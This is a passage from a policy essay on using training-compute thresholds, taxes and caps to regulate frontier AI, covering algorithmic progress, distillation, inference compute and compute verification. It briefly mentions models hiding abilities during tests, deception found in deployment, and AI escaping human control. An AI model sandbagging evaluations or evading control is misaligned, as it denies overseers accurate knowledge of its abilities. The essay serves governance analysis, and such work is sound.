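Algorithmic progress lowers the compute needed for a given ability, through better model designs, training methods and data. Estimates of its speed vary widely. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives a range of threefold to 60-fold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that found two- to sixfold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates in which the required compute halves every six to eight months, or falls roughly three- to fourfold a year. The table starts from an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today.

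| Yearly fall in required compute | Compute needed after two years | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 25 months |
| Sixfold | 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP | 15 months |
| 20-fold | 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP | 9 months |
| 60-fold | 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP | 7 months |

The highest figure comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. It measures catch-up progress, which is how fast the compute needed to match a capability level falls after someone first reaches it. For each level on a general capability index, it tracks the compute of the models that reach that level. The weighted average across levels was a 60-fold reduction a year, but the median was 16-fold, and the post forecast about 20-fold for the following year.

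Some commenters on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected that a few models that used unusually large amounts of compute, such as Grok, could be inflating the estimate. If the first model to reach a capability level used far more compute than necessary, comparing it with a normal successor would make progress look faster than it was. One reply pointed to three levels that didn't include those models, where the compute required still fell 16- to 26-fold a year. Another commenter found these figures reasonable for test scores but still thought they overstated catch-up progress.

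Mertens and colleagues found something in between. Among major developers, the compute needed to reach a modest MMLU-Pro score fell 50-fold over about two years, roughly six- to sevenfold a year. Improvements shared across the field accounted for only a 7.5-fold gain between the first and last periods in their data, and the rest came largely from methods specific to particular developers.

Algorithmic progress may also depend on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of its measured gains, on a logarithmic scale, to switching from an older design to the transformer and to better balancing model size and training data. Both changes help more as compute grows, so part of what looks like progress over time may come from using more compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* very roughly estimates that efficiency at a small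 fixed scale doubled every 13 months, not every eight. If so, people with little compute gain less from new algorithms than the headline rates suggest. That reasoning concerns the main training run, though, and small models can also catch up by learning from bigger ones.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that the main training run improves several-fold a year, but warns readers not to trust the specific numbers. A regulator could reasonably plan for anything from threefold to 20-fold a year, which is too wide a range for scheduling threshold changes years ahead.

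Algorithmic progress can leave compute just as useful for ranking models released in the same year. If every developer becomes three times as efficient, the models keep the same order, and a regulator can divide the threshold by three. Methods that help some models much more than others do more damage to compute as a proxy for danger, and no single adjustment can correct for them.

### Computing power after the main run

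When the European Union drafted its AI Act, the main training run accounted for 90–99% of a model's total training compute, according to an article by Epoch AI and members of Google DeepMind's policy team. Developers have since added reasoning training, which uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI compares GPT-4o with o1, a 2024 reasoning model probably built on it. The extra training likely took less than 10% as much compute as the main run, but o1 scored 77% on a test of graduate-level science, where GPT-4o scored 48%, and 95% on hard mathematics problems, where GPT-4o scored 50%. Part of the improvement came from o1 reasoning for longer when it answers.

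A law can count reasoning training, as California's does, but it counts every FLOP equally, even though the same amount of compute can produce very different gains in ability. Epoch AI thinks the small amount of compute OpenAI spent on reasoning training would have changed GPT-4o's performance very little if it had gone to more of the original training. More reasoning training doesn't always help as much. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, notes that xAI used about 10^26 FLOP on this stage for Grok 4, and that performance doesn't seem to have improved significantly.

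Inference compute weakens the link further, because a user can make the same model more capable by letting it work for longer. Ord estimates that, at current margins, ten times as much inference compute helps as much as three to ten times as much compute in the main training run. If that rate held over a 10,000-fold increase in inference, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could perform like one trained with anything from 8 × 10^25 to 10^28 FLOP. That range extends from below California's threshold to far above it.

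An attacker could afford such an increase for a few important tasks. The 100-billion-parameter model described earlier uses about 2 × 10^14 FLOP for an ordinary answer. Ten thousand times as much, 2 × 10^18 FLOP, would cost about $1.40 at Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices for training compute. Inference often uses chips less efficiently, but even at ten times that price the answer would cost about $14.

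Extra inference can replace only some training compute. Ord notes that performance often stops improving after inference has grown by a few factors of ten, and that raising the plateau takes substantial research. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) estimates that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual inference generally reduces the training compute needed by a factor of about 100. For mathematics and coding, it estimates that using 100,000 to a million times as much reduces it by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. Coding is close to the skills needed for cyberattacks, so extra inference may weaken a compute threshold most against cyberattacks, one of the dangers it is supposed to catch.

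*Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing compute thresholds and concludes that they all count training compute and that none imposes duties based on inference compute. The EU's code of practice calls for developers to take inference compute into account, but only for models the law already covers. Ord suggests adding a lower threshold, perhaps 10^24 FLOP, for models that have had reasoning training, though he admits this would make the rule less clear-cut.

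### Learning from a larger model

In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". The student gets much of the benefit of the teacher's training, but counting only the student's own compute leaves that training out. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the compute, according to Epoch AI. Both were small language models from an earlier era, but Meta later used a related method to train the smaller Llama 4 models from a larger one called Behemoth.

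Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distillation, which trains a "student" model on the answers of a "teacher" model, usually reduces training compute by up to about tenfold. Suppose a company trains a teacher with 5 × 10^26 FLOP and a student of similar ability with 5 × 10^25. In California, the teacher makes the company a frontier developer, but the student is below the threshold for duties that apply to each frontier model. If another company buys the teacher's answers and trains the student on them, it may have no duties.

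Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that a law could cover every student model whose teacher was above the threshold, or could allow for the tenfold saving when counting the compute of reused models. Both ideas require the regulator to know where a model's training data came from. Counting the data is not enough, because the teacher's knowledge also depends on its own training. The EU's count includes the compute used to generate synthetic data, but Pistillo and Villalobos find that the AI Act doesn't address distillation itself.

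Distillation is one reason smaller and open models can catch up quickly. AISI found that open models lagged by four to seven months in cyber tests, but that doesn't show they used less compute. An open model that catches up in five months may have taken more than 10^26 FLOP to train. DeepSeek-V3 is clearer evidence that a model can approach the frontier with less compute. When it came out in December 2024, it was close to the frontier with about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, below both the European and the Californian thresholds.

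### Do the largest runs reach new dangers first?

The best-known case against compute thresholds is *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) by Sara Hooker, who led the research lab of the AI developer Cohere at the time. She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing, and that researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities will appear at which scale. In her view, nobody had justified setting a threshold at 10^25 or 10^26 rather than another number. She also expects developers to exploit vague definitions of compute, citing Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.

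Much of her evidence concerns small models that beat large ones. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed BLOOM, which has 176 billion. But training compute depends on the amount of training text as well as the number of parameters, so a model with a twentieth of the parameters uses the same compute if it trains on 20 times as much text. The 41-fold spread that Mertens and colleagues found supports her view more strongly, because they compared models by compute.

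Some of Hooker's other evidence is less relevant to catastrophes. She notes that toxic text and leaks of private data get worse with scale and already occur in models far below the thresholds, but a filter for biological weapons or major cyberattacks doesn't need to catch those harms. Her complaint that no model in use had crossed 10^26 FLOP is also out of date, since training a leading model now takes about ten times that.

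The main reply is that a dangerous ability will probably appear first in one of the largest models, even if smaller ones acquire it later. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that frontier language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute. The 88% figure for the leading model supports this. Epoch AI criticizes the metric but also expects new capabilities to keep appearing in the models with the highest compute spending. Ord adds that large models, like smaller ones, benefit from more inference.

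Hooker and her critics can both be right, because her examples mostly show small models overtaking older, larger ones. A threshold can catch the first model with a dangerous ability and still miss many of the later ones. Its value depends on how long it takes before a model can be trained to have that ability with less compute than the threshold. Suppose the ability first appears at 10^27 FLOP and the threshold is 10^26. If the required compute falls threefold a year, regulators have about 25 months before an unregistered model can have the ability. If it falls 20-fold a year, they have about nine months. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would double both periods.

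Regulators could use that time to learn what the ability looks like, write a test for it and help likely victims improve their defences. The argument is weaker for specialised systems, such as models trained on biological data, which may be dangerous without ever being among the largest. It also fails if a new method suddenly lets a small model outperform frontier models.

Hooker would replace fixed compute thresholds with one that adjusts to each year's models, and would combine compute with other measures in an index of risk. Heim and Koessler accept that compute should be supplemented with better measures, but call it misguided to choose between compute and capability thresholds, since a law can use both. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) describes a "clear lack of consensus" among researchers on thresholds and suggests that combining compute with test results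 might work better than either alone.

### When developers switch inputs

The correlation between training compute and capability may not last once a rule gives developers a reason to change how they build models. For example, a tax on training compute makes every other input relatively cheaper, so developers can buy better data, distil a larger model, hire people to improve algorithms or use more compute at inference.

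Suppose a model's ability depends on training compute multiplied by inference compute, so that doubling one makes up for halving the other. A developer wants to reach a certain ability as cheaply as possible. If a tax doubles the price of training compute, the developer uses 29% less of it and 41% more inference compute, and the model is as capable as before.

The tax still has some effect, because reaching that ability now costs 41% more and the developer may accept a less capable model. If the tax doubled the price of both inputs, the cost would double and the developer would have no reason to substitute one input for the other. A tax on only part of the process therefore discourages dangerous models less than its rate suggests, and regulators who looked only at training compute would overestimate its success.

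Some switching from training compute to inference compute could reduce risk. Ord points out that if each copy of a model needs 100 times as much inference, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies. Stolen weights are also worth less to someone who wants to run the model at scale. But a group that needs help with only a few tasks, such as making a biological weapon, can pay for the extra inference and has more models to choose from.

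Money spent on better algorithms has longer-lasting effects than money spent on inference. Once a developer finds a way to train the same model with half the compute, other companies may learn it, including those the tax was meant to discourage. A high tax could therefore speed up algorithmic progress, which makes compute a less useful target for regulation. Nobody has measured how strong this effect would be. A tax might instead slow research, because developers also test new algorithms in large training runs.

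A threshold creates less of this pressure than a tax because it mainly tempts developers who would end up just above it. But *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning and inference have become more important since early rules focused mainly on the main training run. Those developers therefore now have more ways to stay below the threshold.

### Research spending instead of compute

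The main alternative is to regulate large AI companies instead of large models. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes that duties begin when a developer spends more than a set amount on AI research and development. The paper's sample law sets the threshold at $1 billion, either spent in the previous calendar year or planned for the current one. Only research aimed at general-purpose models counts, so a company that spends heavily on facial recognition alone, for example, would not be covered.

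A spending threshold is harder to avoid by switching inputs than a compute threshold, because money moved from the main training run to reasoning training, data or researchers still counts. The regulator also doesn't have to decide whether the compute used to train a teacher model counts toward a student model trained on its outputs, or when a modified model becomes a new one.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that some dangers come from how a company behaves rather than from any single model. A developer might fail to protect an algorithm that a foreign government then steals, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. It might run hundreds of small models together, none above a compute threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies with banks, where a failure in the firm's processes can suddenly make a safe product risky. Medicines, by contrast, rarely become more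 dangerous after they leave the factory, so it makes sense to regulate them one at a time.

Some companies will probably try to avoid regulation by splitting their spending between subsidiaries. Banking and labour law already have tests for when to treat companies under common control as one, and there are so few frontier developers that this would be easy to notice.

The more serious weakness is that a model trained with little compute can still be dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that regulating the biggest companies would not be enough if dangerous abilities spread to developers well behind the frontier, and they say they have no very good answer for those developers. DeepSeek-V3 shows that a capable model can be trained with relatively little compute, though its final training run accounts for only part of its developer's research spending.

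Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that lawmakers would have to update a spending threshold much less often than a compute threshold, because the leading companies change more slowly than their models. That is plausible if the aim is to monitor the leading companies, but wrong if it is to cover everyone who can build a model with a particular dangerous ability. If the compute needed for that ability falls threefold a year, a developer who would have to spend $9 billion on training compute to reach it now will need only $1 billion in two years, even if chips get no cheaper. More and more developers could then reach the ability while staying below a fixed spending threshold and its legal duties, just as they could with a fixed compute threshold.

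A company's spending is a cruder guide than training compute to the danger of an individual model. It is the same for the company's weakest model and its strongest, so it can't show which one to test first. It works better for duties that apply to the whole company, such as security, staff vetting and reports on internal use. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention laws that combine the two measures. A law could cover only developers that meet both conditions, which spares small companies but leaves wider gaps in coverage. It could instead cover developers that meet either one, which would include both a rich company with many small models and a poorer one with a single very large training run.

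## How steeply does harm rise with compute?

Even if training compute predicted danger perfectly, a government would still have to decide whether to tax it or cap it. Under Weitzman's test, a cap is better if the harm from each additional unit of compute rises faster than the unit's value to developers falls, and a tax is better if the harm rises more slowly.

People who argue for a cap fear that a little more compute could turn a harmless model into a catastrophic one. Marginal harm would then be close to zero below some danger point and enormous once a model reached it. A tax set slightly too low would let a developer cross that point, while a cap just below it would work however much the developer valued extra compute. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, the blogger felipecalerof recommends caps for misalignment and catastrophic misuse because these risks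 either cause a catastrophe or don't. He prefers taxes for unemployment and other social harms that grow smoothly.

Some test results look like a sudden rise in danger, such as the jump from no successes to complete success on AISI's hardest simulated network. But the models in that test differ in much more than compute, so the results don't show how much of the rise came from compute.

### A danger point nobody can locate

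A sudden jump in harm favours a cap only if the government has some idea where the jump is. Suppose a catastrophe would cost a fixed amount and would happen as soon as a training run passed the danger point. A government that doesn't know where the point lies has to work with expected harm:

expected marginal harm = loss × probability that the danger point lies in the next unit of compute

If the danger point is equally likely to lie anywhere from 10^26 to 10^30 FLOP on a logarithmic scale, each tenfold increase in compute within that range adds 25 percentage points to the probability of catastrophe. If a catastrophe would cause a $400 billion loss, each tenfold increase adds $100 billion of expected harm, whether the run grows from 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP or from 10^28 to 10^29. Marginal expected harm is constant on this scale, which favours a tax, although the actual harm would come all at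 once.

To compare the slopes, the value of compute has to be measured on the same scale as the harm. Marginal harm per FLOP falls in this example, because the second 25 points are spread over ten times as many operations as the first. The scale also matters for a flat tax, since a flat tax per factor of ten charges the same amount each time a run grows tenfold, while a flat tax per FLOP charges ten times as much for each successive factor of ten.

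To continue the example with invented numbers, suppose developers' value for another factor of ten is $100 billion at 10^27 FLOP and falls by $80 billion for each factor of ten above that. Suppose also that this value turns out to be $40 billion higher or lower at every level of compute, with equal probability. A tax of $100 billion per factor of ten leads developers to 10^27.5 FLOP if the value is higher and 10^26.5 if it is lower. Both are ideal, because the tax equals the marginal harm everywhere. A cap at 10^27 misses the ideal by half a factor of ten in either case, and loses $10 billion.

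Now suppose the government is sure that the danger point lies between 10^27 and 10^27.5 FLOP. Marginal harm is zero up to 10^27, then $800 billion per factor of ten. The cap at 10^27 is now ideal. Under the $100 billion tax, developers train up to 10^27.5 if compute is valuable, and the catastrophe is certain. A tax of $140 billion would stop them at 10^27, but if compute turned out to be less valuable, the same tax would stop them at 10^26, and they would give up a lot of safe training.

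| Policy | Average loss if the danger point is anywhere from 10^26 to 10^30 | Average loss if it is between 10^27 and 10^27.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | $62.5 billion | $327.5 billion |
| Tax of $100 billion per factor of ten | $0 | $190 billion |
| Tax of $140 billion per factor of ten | $10 billion | $50 billion |
| Cap at 10^27 FLOP | $10 billion | $0 |

Compared with the ideal amount of compute in each case, the cap loses little if the danger point could be anywhere, while the tax can lose a great deal if the danger is just ahead. If a government is unsure which belief is right, then with these numbers the cap beats every tax rate once the government gives the narrow range more than about a 6% chance. Someone could therefore think the danger point is probably far away and still prefer a cap.

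Choosing between a tax and a cap may matter less than having either. When the danger is just ahead, the $140 billion tax achieves about 85% of the cap's gain over no rule. *Climate Change Catastrophes* (Pizer, 2003) found something similar for a climate threshold beyond which damage rises sharply. Taxes and quantity limits both did far better than no policy, and the difference between them was never more than 10%. But this holds for a tax that takes the catastrophe into account. The $100 billion tax, which suits the wide range, achieves only 42% of the cap's gain in the narrow one.

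Safe training runs also change the odds. Developers have trained models with about 10^27 FLOP without a catastrophe, so someone who started with the wide range should now rule out its first factor of ten. That leaves a 33% chance that the danger point lies in the next factor of ten. This chance rises to 50% if training reaches 10^28 FLOP safely, and to 100% if it reaches 10^29. Marginal harm therefore rises as developers safely train larger models, and the tax should rise with it.

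This depends on being sure that a danger point exists. If we had started with a 60% chance that no run below 10^30 FLOP was dangerous, the same three figures would be 11%, 12.5% and 14%, and a nearly constant tax would be enough. So people who are certain that enough compute leads to disaster have more reason to want a cap than people who think it's only possible, even if neither group knows where the danger starts.

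### Is the most valuable compute also the most dangerous?

A tax lets the most valuable training runs go ahead and stops the others. felipecalerof counts this as an advantage unless the highest bidders also bring the highest risk. His concern is companies that use AI to speed up their own AI research. Such a company might pay almost any price for compute, since each improvement helps it make the next, and the same feedback could make progress too fast to control.

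Over the wide range, where marginal harm is flat, the correlation between surprises in value and harm can make a cap better than a tax. Suppose a new training method makes another tenfold increase in compute worth $40 billion more to developers and also adds $40 billion to the increase's expected harm. The ideal amount of compute stays at 10^27 FLOP. The cap keeps developers there, while the tax lets them go to 10^27.5. If the method adds only $20 billion of harm, the ideal is 10^27.25 FLOP, halfway between the two on a log scale, and the cap and the tax do equally well. So when marginal harm is flat, a cap is better if surprises in harm are more than half as large as the accompanying surprises in value.

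Karp and Traeger trace a similar correlation in climate policy to lasting improvements in clean technology. These improvements make it cheaper to cut emissions now, and they also reduce future emissions, which lowers the damage from a ton emitted today. In AI the link is more direct, because the same ability to find flaws in software is worth money to both a security company and a criminal.

Compute adds more risk in some uses than in others. A company training a model to predict protein structures may value its chips highly and add little risk of losing control of AI. A ton of carbon dioxide does the same harm whatever its source, but felipecalerof points out that a FLOP spent on frontier research doesn't do the same harm as one spent at a startup. A single price on all compute could let dangerous uses through. The better a government can target those uses, by taxing or limiting only frontier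 training, the smaller this problem becomes.

### A few similar developers

A tax has an extra advantage over fixed quotas when many firms have unrelated costs. That extra advantage is probably small in frontier AI, which has only a few firms with similar costs. Weitzman expected cost surprises to be almost perfectly correlated among producers that use similar technology. In the earlier steep case with five developers, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.9 increases the advantage of fixed quotas from 3.2 to about 7, close to the 8 for a single developer.

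A tax has a further problem if the danger comes from one very large model. In Weitzman's calculation, harm depends on total output, so one firm's undershoot can offset another's overshoot. But a training run that stays below the danger point does nothing to offset one that passes it. If five developers pay the same tax and each has an independent 50% chance of training a model above 10^27.5 FLOP, the chance that at least one does is 97%. In this case, having more independent developers makes a tax less reliable and a limit on the size of each run more attractive.

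Company-level limits hold back only the leaders, so followers can catch up, and felipecalerof notes that this makes some risks worse. A government worried about many groups being able to build a weapon may therefore gain less from such limits than one worried about losing control of the most capable system.

### Harm that builds up

Climate change is the best-studied case in which harm comes from an accumulated stock. Newell and Pizer (1998), in *Regulating Stock Externalities Under Uncertainty*, extended Weitzman's model to such cases. The cost of cutting emissions depends on how much is cut this year, but the harm depends on everything that has built up. For carbon dioxide, they found that a one-year tax would bring more than three times the expected net benefit of a one-year quantity limit. Marginal harm would have to rise 7,300 times as steeply for the two to do equally well, or 360 times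 as steeply for policies lasting 40 years.

The main reason is that in their data, the atmosphere held about 34 times as much man-made carbon as people emitted in a year, so even a large mistake in one year barely changed the total.

AI also has a stock, since published models stay in use and nobody can recall them, but it is much smaller relative to the yearly flow. If total training compute has grown about fourfold a year, as the largest runs have, the latest year accounts for three-quarters of all the training compute ever used, and the stock is only 1.3 times the yearly flow. Newell and Pizer warn that their general preference for taxes may not hold if the stock is less than 20 times the flow. Economists' usual argument for a carbon tax therefore doesn't carry over to training compute.

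Persistence matters too, because a mistake that lasts does harm every year. Newell and Pizer multiply the slope of marginal harm by a persistence factor before comparing it with the slope of marginal cost. If harm doesn't otherwise grow over time, the factor is:

persistence factor = (1 + r) / (1 + r − (1 − d)²)

Here r is the yearly discount rate and d is the share of the stock that fades each year. With a discount rate of 5%, the factor is 21 if nothing fades and 1.3 if half the stock fades each year. In the earlier gentle case, marginal harm had a slope of 1 and marginal cost a slope of 2, so the tax was better. The tax would still be better if half the danger from a model faded each year. If the danger never faded, the slope of marginal harm would count as 21, and the cap would be much better.

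Which figure is more accurate depends on the danger. A model that finds software flaws becomes less useful to criminals as people fix those flaws, perhaps within months. A model that helps someone make a virus stays dangerous until there are better vaccines, better detection or tighter controls on DNA synthesis, which could take many years.

Newell and Pizer also found that lasting, unexpected changes in cost favour quantity limits over taxes, because the mistakes they cause under a tax add up from year to year instead of cancelling out. A better training algorithm is such a change, since developers can keep using it in later years.

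If a stock is heading for a threshold that is still far away, they suggest a tax now and a quantity limit later, but if the threshold is close, they suggest a quantity limit immediately. A carbon threshold can be decades away. If training compute grows fourfold a year, the largest runs go from 10^27 to 10^27.5 FLOP in ten months and to 10^29 in a little over three years. A legislature that started with a tax might therefore soon have to replace it with a quantity limit.

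### When the loss has no clear upper limit

Catastrophic harm can depart from the straight lines in Weitzman's formula if it jumps, as in the example above, or if very large losses are likely enough to dominate the average.

A distribution in which extreme outcomes remain fairly likely has a fat tail. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance of a $1 trillion loss, and each loss ten times as large is only five times less likely:

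| Loss | Chance | Contribution to expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | 1 in 100 | $10 billion |
| $10 trillion | 1 in 500 | $20 billion |
| $100 trillion | 1 in 2,500 | $40 billion |

Each line adds twice as much expected harm as the one before, so the total depends on the largest loss the regulator includes. If the tail were thin, with each tenfold larger loss 100 times less likely, the three contributions would be $10 billion, $1 billion and $0.1 billion, and the regulator could safely ignore larger losses.

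Weitzman's later work on climate catastrophes addressed this problem. Tan cites it to support aggressive precaution under deep uncertainty, because ordinary expected-value calculations become unreliable. For AI, the worst outcomes would include human extinction, and people can't agree on a monetary value for that.

Fat tails strongly support strict regulation, but they support a cap only indirectly, since a very high tax is also strict. The practical difference is that to set a tax, the government has to put a dollar figure on the loss, which in the table could be $10 billion, $70 billion or far more. To set a cap, it has to choose a level of compute, and it can start from the levels developers have already used without disaster. This method is crude, because a model might be dangerous long before it does any harm, but it doesn't require the government to put a dollar figure on extinction.

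Irreversibility also favors caution. If a cap turns out to be too strict, the government can raise it and developers can train the models a few years late, but a large enough catastrophe can't be undone. Delay also does permanent harm, including the deaths of people whom better medicine would have saved in the meantime, so irreversibility doesn't justify stopping development however much harm the delay does.

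### A cap that loosens by itself

So far the danger point has stayed in one place. Better algorithms move it down, so a fixed cap gives less protection each year.

If the required compute falls threefold a year, the chance that a run of 10^27 FLOP is catastrophic rises from 25% to 37% after one year in the wide example. In the narrow example, it rises from zero to about 95%, because almost the whole range has moved below the cap. The case for a cap is strongest in the narrow example, but an outdated cap is also most dangerous there. To keep the chance at zero there, the government would have to lower the cap to about 3.3 × 10^26 FLOP within the year.

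*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a white paper on how governments could pause AI development, therefore recommends that regulators be able to revise compute thresholds quickly, using capability tests to decide how far to move them. These tests would help with dangers that testers know how to look for, but the white paper rejects them as the main trigger for a pause because they can't cover every risk.

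A tax also becomes less restrictive over time, because developers will pay more for compute as it becomes more useful to them. felipecalerof sees some benefit in this. Under a cap, improving chips and algorithms widen the gap between what developers are allowed to build and what they could build, which he calls an overhang. As it grows, more groups can afford to exceed the limit, and each has more to gain by doing so. A tax reduces some of that pressure, but it does so by allowing the larger runs that the government wanted to prevent.

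Uncertainty about the next revision can also discourage innovation. The economist Gans (2024) cites a study that found patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability. Developers might react similarly to a compute limit that could change at any time. Announcing a schedule in advance, with a set reduction each year, would avoid part of this effect.

### Waiting to learn

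The value of going slowly depends on what people learn in the meantime. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each sector can switch to a new technology that grows faster than the old one. The new technology may turn out to cause a disaster. If it does, some sectors can't switch back, and the damage is proportional to how productive the technology has become.

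In the main example, the technology has a 20% chance of being disastrous, in which case the disaster arrives after 20 years on average. Each year without a disaster is mild evidence that the technology is safe, so the probability that it is disastrous falls to 13% after ten years and 8% after 20. In a disaster, half of the sectors using the technology would be unable to give it up, and the yearly damage would be between one and five times a sector's output.

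The best policy is then to adopt the new technology very slowly at first. If it grows by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%, under their formula about 3% of sectors use the new technology after 20 years and 29% after 30, with full adoption after a little over 40. If the new technology grows by 3.8%, full adoption takes almost 60 years. Faster growth means slower adoption because the potential damage grows with the technology, and because a short delay sacrifices little when most of the benefits lie far in the future. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, faster growth means faster adoption.

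Private companies would adopt the technology too early, since they count only part of the damage. A tax can correct this, and the ideal tax varies by sector. It falls to zero over time only if people learn about the danger faster than the technology grows, which seems doubtful for AI at its present pace. A single tax for all sectors would delay adoption everywhere without changing which sectors adopt first, so the most dangerous uses would still come first if companies are keenest on them. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until it has proved fairly safe. Correlated harm and value favour this ban, which is a quantity limit of zero, for the same reason they favour a cap on compute.

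The model's exact timetable shouldn't be applied to AI. The model works only if the new technology grows more slowly than the discount rate, here 4% a year, and it covers the use of a technology, not the training of more powerful versions. Its most debatable assumption is that people learn at the same speed however little they use the technology. Gans finds that if regulators learn about harms mainly from real use, faster adoption is generally better, especially if adoption can be reversed.

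Both kinds of learning occur with catastrophic AI risk. People discover cheating, deception and new forms of misuse by deploying models, which is a reason to let moderately capable models spread. But nobody can safely learn by trial and error whether a system could permanently escape human control. Gans's argument therefore supports not restricting smaller models more than it supports removing a limit on the largest.

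felipecalerof argues that a six-month pause long before the danger point would achieve little, because safety research is most productive on models that are nearly dangerous, and developers would catch up quickly once the pause ended. He prefers a limit that rises slowly through the critical range. Such a limit would be hard to time, because the range given above is wide and nobody knows when it has begun.

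### Rival governments

Weitzman's finding that each country can apply the slope test to its own harms and costs assumes that the countries' uncertainties are independent. That condition is hard to meet in AI because a new training method soon spreads abroad and raises the value of compute everywhere. If every government relied on taxes, training runs would then grow in every country in the same year.

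A clear danger point makes restraint easier for rivals. In the narrow example, a country that counts only half the harm expects to lose $200 billion in a catastrophe. Even if compute is valuable, training beyond 10^27 FLOP is worth only $122.5 billion to developers, so the country would stop there out of self-interest. It would be tempted to go further only if it counted less than about 31% of the harm. In the wide example, the same country counts only $50 billion of harm for each tenfold increase in compute, and would allow training up to about 10^27.6 FLOP on average, four times the ideal amount.

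This assumes that the country's own restraint prevents the catastrophe. If the country expects a rival to cross the danger point anyway, it suffers the same loss whether or not it stops, which is Tan's argument about companies in a race. In that case, neither a national tax nor a national cap is much use without an agreement with the rival. *Keep the Future Human* argues that the limits in such an agreement should be hard and unambiguous, so that each side can tell whether the other is complying. A tax suits such an agreement poorly because a government can return the money to its own laboratories as a subsidy.

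### Evidence that would change the choice

It would be useful to train models of several sizes in the same way and test each for a single dangerous ability. If the success rate rose from 5% to 95% as compute tripled, and the same happened with other training methods, a government would have good reason to cap training runs just below that range. If the same rise took a thousandfold increase in compute, a tax on compute would be more attractive, and the exact level of any cap would matter less.

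Evidence about who pays most for compute could also settle the matter. A tax would direct compute to safer developers if the highest bidders for chips turned out to have the strongest security and safeguards, but to riskier ones if they were mainly companies racing to automate their own research. Mistakes under a tax would also do much less harm if defenders consistently neutralised each new model's dangerous abilities within months.

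The facts so far tend to support a limit on the largest training runs, though they don't show where it should be. There are few developers, their costs move together, the compute used in a year is large compared with the total used before it, and the same abilities often bring both profit and danger. But this argument applies only to harm from unusually powerful models. If most of the danger came from millions of copies of ordinary models, each adding a little, harm would rise smoothly with use, and a tax on inference compute would suit it better than any cap on training.

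## Can compute be counted and limits enforced?

A limit on the largest training runs works only if governments can find those runs and stop them. Supporters of compute rules think this is easier than testing what a model can do or tracing harm to the model's developer. Sastry and colleagues base their argument on four properties of AI chips.

The chips used to train large AI models are detectable, so a government can learn who can train one. They are excludable, meaning that sellers can refuse to supply particular buyers. A government can therefore steer chips towards some uses and cut off developers that break the rules. The chips are also quantifiable, so a law can specify an amount that an inspector can check. Few companies make them, so a government can track most of the supply by dealing with those firms.

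However, thresholds and caps on training apply to calculations, so an inspector who has counted 10,000 chips in a building still has to find out what calculations they ran.

### Checking a declared figure

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document the compute, training time and energy they used. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) explain how a regulator could check those figures in *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. They would have each developer calculate its total in two ways. One is the rule of thumb based on parameters and training tokens. The other starts from the hardware:

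training compute = number of chips × peak speed × training time × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves in practice. It is usually between 20% and 60% for language models, because chips spend part of the time waiting for data or for earlier calculations to finish.

The rule of thumb gives 6 × 10^24 FLOP for the earlier model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens. The hardware formula gives the same figure if the developer declares 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s, running for 1.5 million seconds at 40% utilisation.

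Real figures rarely match so closely. Erben and colleagues expect honest estimates to agree within a factor of two, and would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance. If the gap is in between, the regulator can ask for the inputs to each formula. It needs to know the number format, for example, since chips run about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. It probably doesn't want a log from every chip, because in a cluster of 100,000 chips some hardware fails about every half hour. Erben and colleagues suggest accepting averages for the whole cluster.

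Electricity use gives a third estimate. If each of the 10,000 chips draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, the declared run uses about 5.8 gigawatt-hours. If the data centre's records show twice that, the chips probably ran longer than the developer said, or did other work too.

A developer that lies consistently can pass the comparison between the two formulas. Suppose a run really took 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, and the developer halves both the training tokens and the training time in its report. Both formulas then give 0.8 × 10^26 FLOP, which is below California's threshold. Erben and colleagues accept that comparing a developer's own figures can't detect fraud. To verify the figures directly, the regulator or a trusted third party would need access to the hardware.

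If the developer rents its chips, the cloud company can help check how much compute it used. The company knows from its billing records how many chips the customer had, how they were connected and for how long. Tens of thousands of chips on one fast network for two months suggest a large training run, and multiplying their combined speed by the time gives an upper limit on its size. This check is weak if the developer and the cloud company are closely tied, or if the developer divides the work among several cloud companies. It also isn't clear that the AI Act gives regulators a right to the data, and about 75% of data centres are outside Europe. Erben and colleagues therefore consider a voluntary scheme, in which developers ask their cloud company to confirm the figures.

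A regulator that doubts a declared compute total can look for a power bill or a rental contract, but it has no comparable evidence to look for when a model hides an ability during a test.

### Finding runs that nobody declared

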